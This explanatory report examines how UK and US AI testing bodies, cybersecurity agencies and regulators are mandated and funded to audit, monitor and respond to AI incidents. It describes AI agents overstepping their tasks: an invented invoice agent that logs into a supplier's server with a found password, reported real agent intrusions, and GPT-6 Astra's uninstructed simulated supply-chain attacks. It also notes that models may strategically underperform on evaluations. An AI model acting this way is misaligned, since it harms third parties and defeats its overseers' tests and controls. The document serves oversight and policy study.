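# Mandates and funding of AI safety institutes, cybersecurity agencies and financial regulators for AI audit, monitoring and incident response

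## What do a mandate and a budget allow a public body to do?

A mandate is the set of tasks a legislature, president or minister gives a public body. A budget is the money the body may spend on those tasks in a stated period. Governments now expect public bodies to test advanced AI models, check what developers claim about them, watch for threats and step in when an AI system causes harm. To inspect a model, a public body needs access from the developer, engineers who can do the work and money to pay them, so a legal right to inspect is not enough on its own.

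Some of the bodies are new. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models and researches their risks. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes its US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. (The Trump administration has called AI "super intelligence", or SI, since September 2026.) Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and several other countries also run institutes, mostly for testing and research. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can serve many uses.

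Older bodies have added AI to their existing work. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises member states and EU institutions and helps them coordinate when attacks cross borders. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect US civilian federal networks and the operators of critical infrastructure. Financial regulators, including the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the US Federal Reserve and the EU's three supervisory authorities, oversee the banks, insurers and markets that use AI.

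### Four tasks and one incident

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision, using tools such as browsers, code or accounts. Suppose a manufacturer uses one to match invoices with deliveries, and an invoice is missing. The agent finds a password for the supplier's server in an old email, logs in and copies the file. Nobody at the manufacturer asked for this, and the supplier never agreed to it. This example is invented and mild, but OpenAI and Anthropic reported real intrusions by their own agents in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

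An alignment evaluation tests whether a model does what its developers and users intend, including when it could deceive them or exceed its instructions. Here a tester would try to find the behaviour before the agent goes on sale. The tester builds a mock office, leaves a password where the agent will come across it, sets a task that is easier with the password, and counts how often the agent uses it to log in. In a second round, the tester explicitly forbids the agent to use other people's passwords. If the count stays high, confusion about the rules is unlikely to explain it. The tester also checks whether the agent mentions the login in its final report. Good results should be read with some caution, because Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect more capable systems to be more likely to underperform strategically, which would make a test misleading.

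An audit independently checks a developer's or firm's claims and controls against a stated standard and reports its findings. Brundage and colleagues distinguish two parts of an audit, verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. In the invoice case, the developer may claim that it tested for misuse of passwords, and the manufacturer may have a policy that limits the agent to two folders. To check these, the auditor needs more than public information, because the work involves reading the test records, interviewing staff and trying out the folder permissions.

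The two terms sometimes overlap in practice. Hindustan Times reports that technology companies agreed in a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Much of that work is alignment evaluation by the definitions above.

Threat monitoring is the continuous collection and analysis of signs of attack, vulnerability or unexpected system behaviour. The supplier's log shows a login at an odd hour, and the manufacturer may have a log of the agent's actions. A cybersecurity agency that receives both, and similar records from other companies, could notice that the same agent product is entering servers in several places. Monitoring also compensates for how quickly audits go out of date. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that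 a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Incident response means containing, investigating and recovering from a harmful event, and warning others about it. The manufacturer stops the agent, the supplier changes the password, both keep their logs, and the developer preserves the exact version of the model so that investigators can examine it. The supplier then checks what else the agent opened. ExecutiveGov (2025) summarises guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which groups such steps under detecting, responding and recovering, and includes notifying others.

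In October 2026, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and CISA adapted that guidance to AI agents, issuing voluntary practices for companies that train and evaluate highly capable ones. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The invoice agent's case comes close to this definition, although it happened in an ordinary office and not in a developer's test environment. If an attacker had hidden the login instruction in an invoice, the event would fall outside the definition, even though the supplier would have lost the same file.

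### When a developer refuses access

Each of these tasks requires access to private material: a model before its release, a developer's test records, or the logs of two companies. If a company refuses access, what happens next depends on whether the public body relies on a voluntary agreement, an executive instruction or a statutory power.

Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides what to share. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISSI, then called CAISI, signed agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Brundage and colleagues report that such testing by the UK and US institutes found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment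 that draws on non-public information. If the maker of the invoice agent declines, an institute can test the version on public sale and announce that the developer declined, but it cannot demand the test records or impose a fine.

An executive instruction is an order from a president or minister to officials. It binds those officials but gives them no new power over companies. The main US example in AI is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026). In it, President Trump told federal agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework through which developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) could engage with the government before release. Mondaq reports that the government asks for access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and that the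 order expressly creates no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The law firm Alston & Bird reads the order the same way.

A developer can therefore refuse without breaking the order. The analysis on Mondaq, a lawyer's forecast, suggests that participation may still be close to mandatory in practice, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. A company that sells to the government has more to lose by refusing than one that does not.

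An instruction can direct officials to apply existing law to a new problem. In the same order, the President directed the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing criminal law against people who use AI to break into computers, or who use AI agents to access data unlawfully for a criminal purpose (Latham & Watkins, 2026). This approach might not cover the invoice case, because the main US computer-crime statute requires intentional or knowing conduct, and nobody at the manufacturer intended the login.

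Instructions are also easy to change. CNA, citing The Information, reported in October 2026 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026) that CAISSI staff were informally answering to a White House office. That arrangement, which did not need a vote in Congress, raised concerns about the centre's independence.

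A statutory power is an ability, written into law, to compel others. Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, can demand documents and datasets, see source code under certain conditions, inspect premises without notice and have a system withdrawn from the market (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The AI Office has comparable powers to investigate providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. Both the national authorities and the AI Office can impose fines. According to the European Commission (2026), its enforcement powers and those of the national authorities apply from 2 August 2026.

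The Commission can punish a company for failing to cooperate, but it needs national authorities if anyone has to use physical force. Gardhouse and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Michiel Luchtman, describe this as the difference between compulsion and coercion. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies and expects to use formal powers when those fall short. A developer in such a dialogue knows that formal powers may follow, which is not the case when an institute without those powers makes the same request.

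Some powers over AI also come from laws that legislators wrote for other purposes. Anthropic suspended its top models in 2026 after a US export control order, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Export controls can keep a model from customers, but they do not give CAISSI a right to test it.

### How the money arrives

In the United States, the President sends Congress a budget request for each fiscal year, which begins on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Congress then uses an authorization to permit a programme and sometimes cap its spending, and a separate appropriation to provide the money. If Congress has passed no appropriation by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps most spending near the previous year's rate and generally bars new programmes. Congress often appropriates one sum for a large account and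 specifies a small office's share only in an accompanying statement.

An invented Model Testing Office shows how three "budgets" can exist for the same year.

| Step for fiscal year 2027 | Sum | What the office can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Up to $50 million | Nothing yet; the sum is a ceiling |
| President's request | $20 million | Nothing yet; the sum is a proposal |
| Appropriation | $30 million | Hire staff and sign contracts |

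A news story could give any of the three figures as the office's budget, and could report a cut or a rise depending on which one it compares with the previous year's. If the office received $25 million the year before, the President proposed a cut of $5 million and Congress enacted a rise of $5 million. The office's spending is a fourth number. By September it may have signed contracts and paid salaries worth $28 million while only $19 million has left the Treasury, because contractors bill later.

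In Britain, the Treasury sets limits for each department in a spending review that covers several years, and the Chancellor can revise those plans in a Budget. Parliament votes each department's money annually, and ministers and officials then divide it among their units. Funding for a unit such as the AI Security Institute therefore depends on an internal allocation, and the public figure for it often comes from a ministerial announcement. Such figures should be reported with the years they cover, because the money may not be spread evenly. To take another invented sum, a promise of £90 million over three years might mean £15 million in the first year and £45 million in the last.

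An EU agency such as ENISA gets most of its funding from an annual subsidy in the EU budget, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt together. The subsidy comes with an establishment plan, which sets the agency's approved number of posts. An agency that receives extra money but no extra posts can commission a study or hire contract staff, but it cannot enlarge its core staff. The AI Office has no such subsidy because it is part of the Commission and draws on the Commission's own staff and programmes.

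Levy funding comes from fees that a regulator charges the firms it oversees. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority funds itself this way, so it does not have to compete for tax money each year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also collects fees, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. A regulator can levy only the firms it has legal authority over, so an AI developer that no financial law covers pays nothing towards the supervision of banks that use its models.

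### Why agents fit older mandates badly

EU law does not define an AI agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* argues that it does not need to, because the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover agents. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents fall within the Act, but object that its rules suit a product whose risks an authority can judge once, when it reaches the market.

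An inspector who sees an AI system work well in one setting may learn little about how it will perform in another, as an experiment by Anthropic illustrates. The company had its model Claude run a small vending business, which lost money. Months later, with improved models and better oversight tools, the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console. One shop is weak evidence, and the losses were trivial.

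The AI Act's risk classes raise a similar problem. Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk systems. That class depends heavily on intended purpose, and matching invoices is not among the sensitive uses the Act lists. The invoice agent's purpose was the same before and after it logged in to the supplier's server, but the set of accounts it could reach had changed. Classification is hard even without agents. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 AI uses in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that whether other EU laws apply depends on what an agent does once it is in use. A company may therefore learn which authorities it answers to only after the agent has acted.

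California and New York instead place their heaviest duties on large developers, whatever the product. This avoids some of the trouble with classification, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that a capable agent from a small company may escape those duties.

Cybersecurity agencies face a different difficulty because their work developed around networks, intruders and software flaws. The invoice agent used a valid password and exploited no flaw, so it would look like an employee of a known customer to the supplier's security software. Fixing the problem may require changing the permissions the manufacturer gave its agent or the way the developer trained the model, and an agency that defends networks may have no authority over either.

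If the manufacturer were instead a bank, its supervisor could question it about the agent, but *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) finds that the main US supervisory framework for banks' models does not cover autonomous agents. The facts are also spread across several companies, since one may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third supplied the tool that opened the connection. Gardhouse and colleagues note that toolmakers often count as neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act. A financial regulator can usually reach such companies only through the bank's contracts. The exception is a critical third party, a technology supplier that so many financial firms depend on that regulators may oversee it directly.

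## What can the UK AI Security Institute do, and who pays for it?

The UK AI Security Institute tests models and advises ministers but has no statutory powers. Developers share unreleased models with it voluntarily, and it cannot block a model it considers dangerous. Its funding comes mainly from taxes, through the Cabinet Office, a central government department.

### From a taskforce to the Cabinet Office

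The institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team inside government with about £100 million in initial funding. On 2 November that year, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its job was to test new types of frontier AI before and after release. Its remit covered risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

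Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks he wanted it to concentrate on, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change, although its original remit had included bias. The government told Parliament that the institute would test models from any country, open or closed. Anyone can download an open model, so the institute can test one without asking the developer.

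In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for the institute and for AI strategy would move to the Cabinet Office. The institute's website was out of date at the end of November and still placed it in DSIT. The Cabinet Office has since spoken publicly for the institute. In September it announced a new vice-chair, Jade Leung, who also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

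No Act of Parliament defines the institute's tasks, so ministers can rename, move or redirect it, and they did so twice in eighteen months. The second change worried Ian Hogarth, its chair since it was founded. He warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports. Losing staff would hurt the institute more than most public bodies, because it recruits engineers who could earn more at AI companies.

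### £66 million a year, and £120 million more

The government allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the US centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, or £60 million. Either the budget had stayed near its 2025/26 level by November 2026 or the Associated Press was using the older figure.

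Larger sums appear in government statements, but they cover more than the institute. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office counts £200 million from the last Spending Review and another £500 million from the October 2026 Budget. Both figures cover several purposes, including testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced "an additional £120 million" for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) assigns the money to testing new systems and developing technical standards. The £120 million is presumably part of the £500 million, so adding the two would probably count it twice.

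The Treasury did not state how many years the £120 million covers. In the same announcement, it promised £23 million over three years to the AI Economics Institute, a separate research body, and £10 million per year for work on jobs. If the AI Security Institute keeps its £66 million annual budget and receives the whole £120 million in one year, its budget for that year would nearly triple to £186 million. If the £120 million is spread evenly, the annual budget would be £106 million over three years or £96 million over four.

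It is also uncertain how much of the £120 million is new. "Additional" normally means on top of existing plans, but the Treasury named no baseline, so some of the money could replace funding that was about to end. The Chancellor has committed to the sum, but it is still subject to Parliament's annual vote.

### How a test happens without a legal power

Before the institute tests an unreleased model, it and the developer have to agree on which version it will see, for how long, and what it may publish afterwards. In the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Kanishka Narayan (2025), then a junior minister and now the minister for AI, described the institute's evaluations as a "voluntary collaboration" with leading developers. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, writes of "long-standing arrangements" with the major companies.

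The developer then gives the institute's testers access to the model before its public release. Companies add filters that detect and refuse dangerous requests, and a tester who uses only the filtered product learns how well the filters work. To find out what the model could do for someone who got past them, the institute needs a version with the filters switched off, which only the developer can supply.

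In the third step, the institute's staff give the model tasks and record what it does. To test an agent, they build a simulated computer network, give the agent a goal and some tools, and run the same task many times, because an agent may behave differently on each run. The institute wrote the software for this, called Inspect, and publishes it for others to use. Several other national institutes have adopted it, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

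The institute next reports privately to the developer, which can repair weaknesses before release. The findings stay private at this stage because publicly describing an unrepaired weakness would help attackers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. The developer may fix a vulnerability, delay the model or release it unchanged, and the institute cannot overrule that decision.

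Publication is the institute's last step and covers only part of its work. The institute had tested over 30 models by October 2025, according to Narayan. It publishes some results for individual models and combines others in a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes how capabilities are changing across the industry. Ministers also receive findings and sometimes pass them on.

If a developer refuses early access and the institute tests the public version instead, the institute works with the filters on and finds problems only after release.

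### What the 2026 tests found

In April 2026 ministers used one of the institute's results to warn companies about AI-assisted hacking. The UK government's *Open letter to business leaders* reports that the institute tested Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and found it substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. The ministers added that such capabilities were growing faster than expected.

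The institute tested how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent, would break into computers outside its task without being asked, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026). The institute had access to the model before release, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, and ran the test entirely in simulation, so no real system was at risk. The testers counted break-ins made through supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or a supplier it relies on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

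The comparison between the two models is more informative than either percentage alone. It suggests that the newer model is more likely to overstep its task, or better at succeeding when it does, and these explanations would call for different remedies. Because the simulation ran with the filters off, it cannot show how often Astra would attack a supplier in an ordinary office.

The result also differs from the institute's earlier report. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the first *Frontier AI Trends Report* found early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in any model. The tests may have differed, so the two findings are not clear evidence of a trend.

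The Astra figures became public on 28 September, several weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, so a customer who wanted to see them before buying would have had to wait.

### Money from the companies it tests

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for alignment research. Part of the money comes from OpenAI and Microsoft.

Critics of such arrangements object that a tester should not take money from the companies it tests. OpenAI contributes to the fund, and the institute evaluates OpenAI's models. Staff who hope for a second contribution might soften or delay a finding. Even if they never do, outsiders have less reason to trust a favourable result.

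The reply is that OpenAI is not paying for the assessment of its own product, because the fund gives grants to outside researchers while the institute's evaluations run on its public budget. Companies that profit from AI also have good reason to share the cost of making it safe. The Astra result gives this reply some support, because the institute published an unflattering number about a donor's most important model, but one case doesn't show whether the institute has held anything back elsewhere.

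Separating the two budgets deals with the more obvious conflict of interest but leaves a deeper one. The institute relies on OpenAI for early access to its models, which the company can withdraw at any time. Public money could replace OpenAI's contribution but not this access, so testers would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if the Alignment Project did not exist.

Similar ties are appearing elsewhere in the British government. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide a new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in prepaid use of their models. The public contribution is £100 million. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, questioned Matt Clifford's appointment to a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford meant to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Her letter,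 the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), calls this a clear conflict of interest.

### When access stopped

Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of MPs found the young institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit. The MPs wanted the government to name the companies. By May 2026 the situation had improved, and a minister told the Commons that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they released models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

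On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access, although it had given access to similar bodies in the United States. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. De Zoete told MPs that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. He said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

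Politico then reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A US official justified it by saying "they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

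The Trump administration reversed the request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that American developers could again share models early without coming into conflict with the administration. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to lobbying by Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, the interval between the two newspaper reports. The gap for Mythos 5.1 had begun more than three weeks earlier. It is less certain that the White House caused that part, since Anthropic gave no public reason beyond the restriction to US organisations.

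Budget played no role in this. The institute had the staff and software to test Mythos 5.1 but did not have the model.

### The letter of 29 November

The institute is freer to advise than to inspect. On 29 November 2026 its two directors set out their view of the risks in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter the next day and quoted from it before a committee of MPs.

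The directors' central judgement is that AI capabilities could, on the current course, grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remain "highly uncertain". One reason is that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The directors wrote that the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes them as saying that existing safety methods have "significant limitations". The directors see no reliable evidence that these methods will be adequate for much more capable systems.

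The letter is a forecast by people who see unreleased models, which gives it some weight, but it contains no test that an outsider could repeat. The statement about safety methods is firmer than the warning about control, because it concerns evidence that does not exist today, while the warning depends on how quickly AI develops and oversight improves.

Burnham responded with four principles that he wants the G20 to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. They cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he also gave the institute the new task of publishing details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He offered the companies the institute's expertise for independent evaluation of their models, though they remain free to decline.

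### Should the institute have statutory powers?

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The government also committed to putting the institute on a "statutory footing" in its reply to an earlier committee report, as the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records. An Act could have established the institute and protected it from sudden reorganisation without letting it demand anything from companies, and the government's stated aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary role. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a planned bill that would have made the companies' existing safety commitments binding and moved the institute out of its department.

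The bill had not appeared by April 2026, when Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a question about compulsory safety assessments by arguing that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. He described the institute's role as building evidence for government. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, concerns essential services and their suppliers.

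Supporters of compulsion argue that a public body should not need a company's permission to check whether its product is dangerous. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents. The committee also pointed out that, even with access, if the institute judges a model unsafe and the developer disagrees, the developer's judgement prevails. Companies told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each applies its own threshold for what is unsafe.

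The argument against compulsion is that the institute would lose the cooperation it has now. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for the institute's ability to test the most significant new models. A developer can be open with a tester that has no power to punish it. It can supply a version without filters, let its engineers answer questions and discuss weaknesses it has not yet fixed. If the same findings could lead to a fine or a ban, the company's lawyers would have reason to hand over only what the law requires, and a law requiring candour is much harder to write than one requiring access to a model.

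To separate the two jobs, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator distinct from the institute. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, prohibit a release or suspend a service. The institute would supply technical evidence to ministers. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes making the institute the regulator instead, because it already has the expertise. The committee's design better protects developers' cooperation with the institute, but only partly, because developers would know that what they showed the institute could influence the ministers who set the rules.

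Neither design fully addresses what happened in September. The committee notes that firms in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but enforcing that rule would deprive its own businesses of the model. A British duty might still have helped against the White House's request, because no one has cited any legal force behind the request and the duty would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a legal reason to decline it. But under an American export control order, like the one that led Anthropic to suspend its top models, a company could not comply with both the order to withhold a model and a British law to share it.

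Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead conclude from the episode that the institute should depend less on early access to models. They want it to set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, research ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions, and help British testing firms become trusted suppliers. Much of this work does not require access to unreleased models. Supporting an industry would go beyond the institute's current remit as a research body, but ministers could widen that remit without an Act of Parliament.

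## Who tests frontier AI for the US government?

The main civilian tester is CAISI, a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Like the UK institute, it gets access to unreleased models only if developers agree. It receives about $10 million a year, has had no permanent director since July 2026, and increasingly answers to the White House. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also works on cyber defence, is also part of the government's testing plans. One bill in Congress would make the NSA's review of new models compulsory.

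### Three names and no statute

The centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unsigned wiki. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that, under President Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained about "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. He kept the voluntary agreements and told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to compare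 American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

The change to CAISSI in 2026 was mostly a change of wording. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page about its AI work, used the administration's new term by 30 September, and the centre had its new name by mid-October. The six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

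Neither change required a vote, because Congress funds the centre but has not established it by statute. Its authority comes from the Commerce Secretary's decisions and NIST's general responsibility for standards, so a later secretary could change its tasks or close it.

None of the six tasks mentions AI agents or loss of control, but the list of risks is open-ended and the centre has worked on both. It has written about cheating in evaluations of agents on its research blog, and in October it issued incident practices with the NSA and CISA, covering agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take.

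### Is the budget $10 million, $15 million or $28 million?

Published figures for the centre differ because some describe money Congress has provided and others describe money the President has asked for.

| Figure | Fiscal year | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 | Enacted | The centre's share of $55 million for AI at NIST |
| $11 million | 2026, carried into 2027 | NIST's base for its request | The centre before any increase |
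| $27 million | 2027 | Requested | The base plus $16 million to expand the centre |
| $28 million | 2027 | Requested, as shown in NIST's slides | The base plus the whole $17 million rise for AI |
| $15 million | Not stated | Attributed to the Institute for Progress | An "operating budget" |

The first figure appears in a letter to House appropriators from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives it as "up to $10 million", which would make it a ceiling. The wiki also puts the institute's first budget at $10 million in March 2024. If that is right, the centre's funding has barely changed since it opened.

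NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* starts from $56 million for AI and $11 million for the centre, each $1 million more than in the letter. NIST does not explain the differences, but the same $1 million may account for both.

For fiscal 2027 the President requested $73 million for AI at NIST, an increase of $17 million. The House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), divides the increase into $947,000 of adjustments to existing costs and $16.053 million to expand the centre. Adding the expansion to the centre's $11 million base gives $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, apparently because it includes the adjustments in the centre's budget. The lower figure is more accurate because the adjustments cover NIST's whole AI programme.

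The $15 million figure is harder to trace. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also signed the letter that puts the figure at $10 million, and no line in NIST's request matches the higher sum. Money left over from earlier years might explain the difference, since NIST expected to commit $70 million to AI in fiscal 2026 although Congress had appropriated only $56 million for that year. NIST doesn't say how much of the leftover money, if any, went to the centre.

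NIST would spend about $11 million of the extra $16 million on rapid testing of American and foreign models, and the other $5 million on research and published evaluations, including work to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". It wants 34 new posts, including five for AI research scientists, five for evaluation scientists and two for specialists in cyber offence. These jobs would pay about $144,000 or $169,000, so the centre would still depend on people willing to earn less than an AI company might pay them.

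The House's position on the increase is unclear. Its draft for fiscal 2027 would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, according to Gates and Szakal, close to the President's $729.2 million and 14 percent below the 2026 level. Their summary does not show the centre's share. If the centre's funding grows within that total, other laboratory work will have to be cut further. Gates and Szakal listed no Senate figure in June, when both chambers were still working on their versions. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, and in November ABC News still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year.

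### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 offered developers a new way to show the government their models early. It gave agencies including NIST, the NSA, CISA and the Treasury 60 days to act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

The process begins with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations. Agencies use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the developer and the government choose these partners together. The government could therefore see the model well ahead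 of the public launch.

Because the order creates no mandatory licence or preclearance, the government cannot use it to delay a release merely because a test went badly. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) still describes a change in attitude, with recognition that models with advanced cyber capabilities may need closer cooperation between government and industry.

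Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed the signing because he disliked "certain aspects", according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the technology industry.

Despite the framework's limits, the government still has other powers. In June it blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, on national security grounds. The block lasted nearly three weeks, until Lutnick announced that the company had dealt with the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Developers have reason to consider that block when deciding whether to volunteer a model.

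Reuters (2026), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, reported that CAISI plays a role in the order's framework. The order does less for the centre than that role might suggest, because the decisive benchmark is classified and the centre's task is to lead unclassified evaluations. The centre can help other agencies with classified work, but the NSA is better placed to lead it.

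The benchmark also measures a model's cyber skill and doesn't test whether it obeys instructions. The invoice agent needed little skill to log in with a password it had found, so a model could behave that way often and still fall below the threshold for a covered frontier model.

### Two directors gone and fewer reports

Collin Burns became CAISI's director in April 2026 and left within a week. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites the Washington Post, the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. A former employee of a developer may have a conflict of interest when testing its models, but excluding everyone with such experience would deprive the centre of many of the people who know how frontier models work.

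Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. The administration did not say why. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head of the centre. In November he was still doing both jobs.

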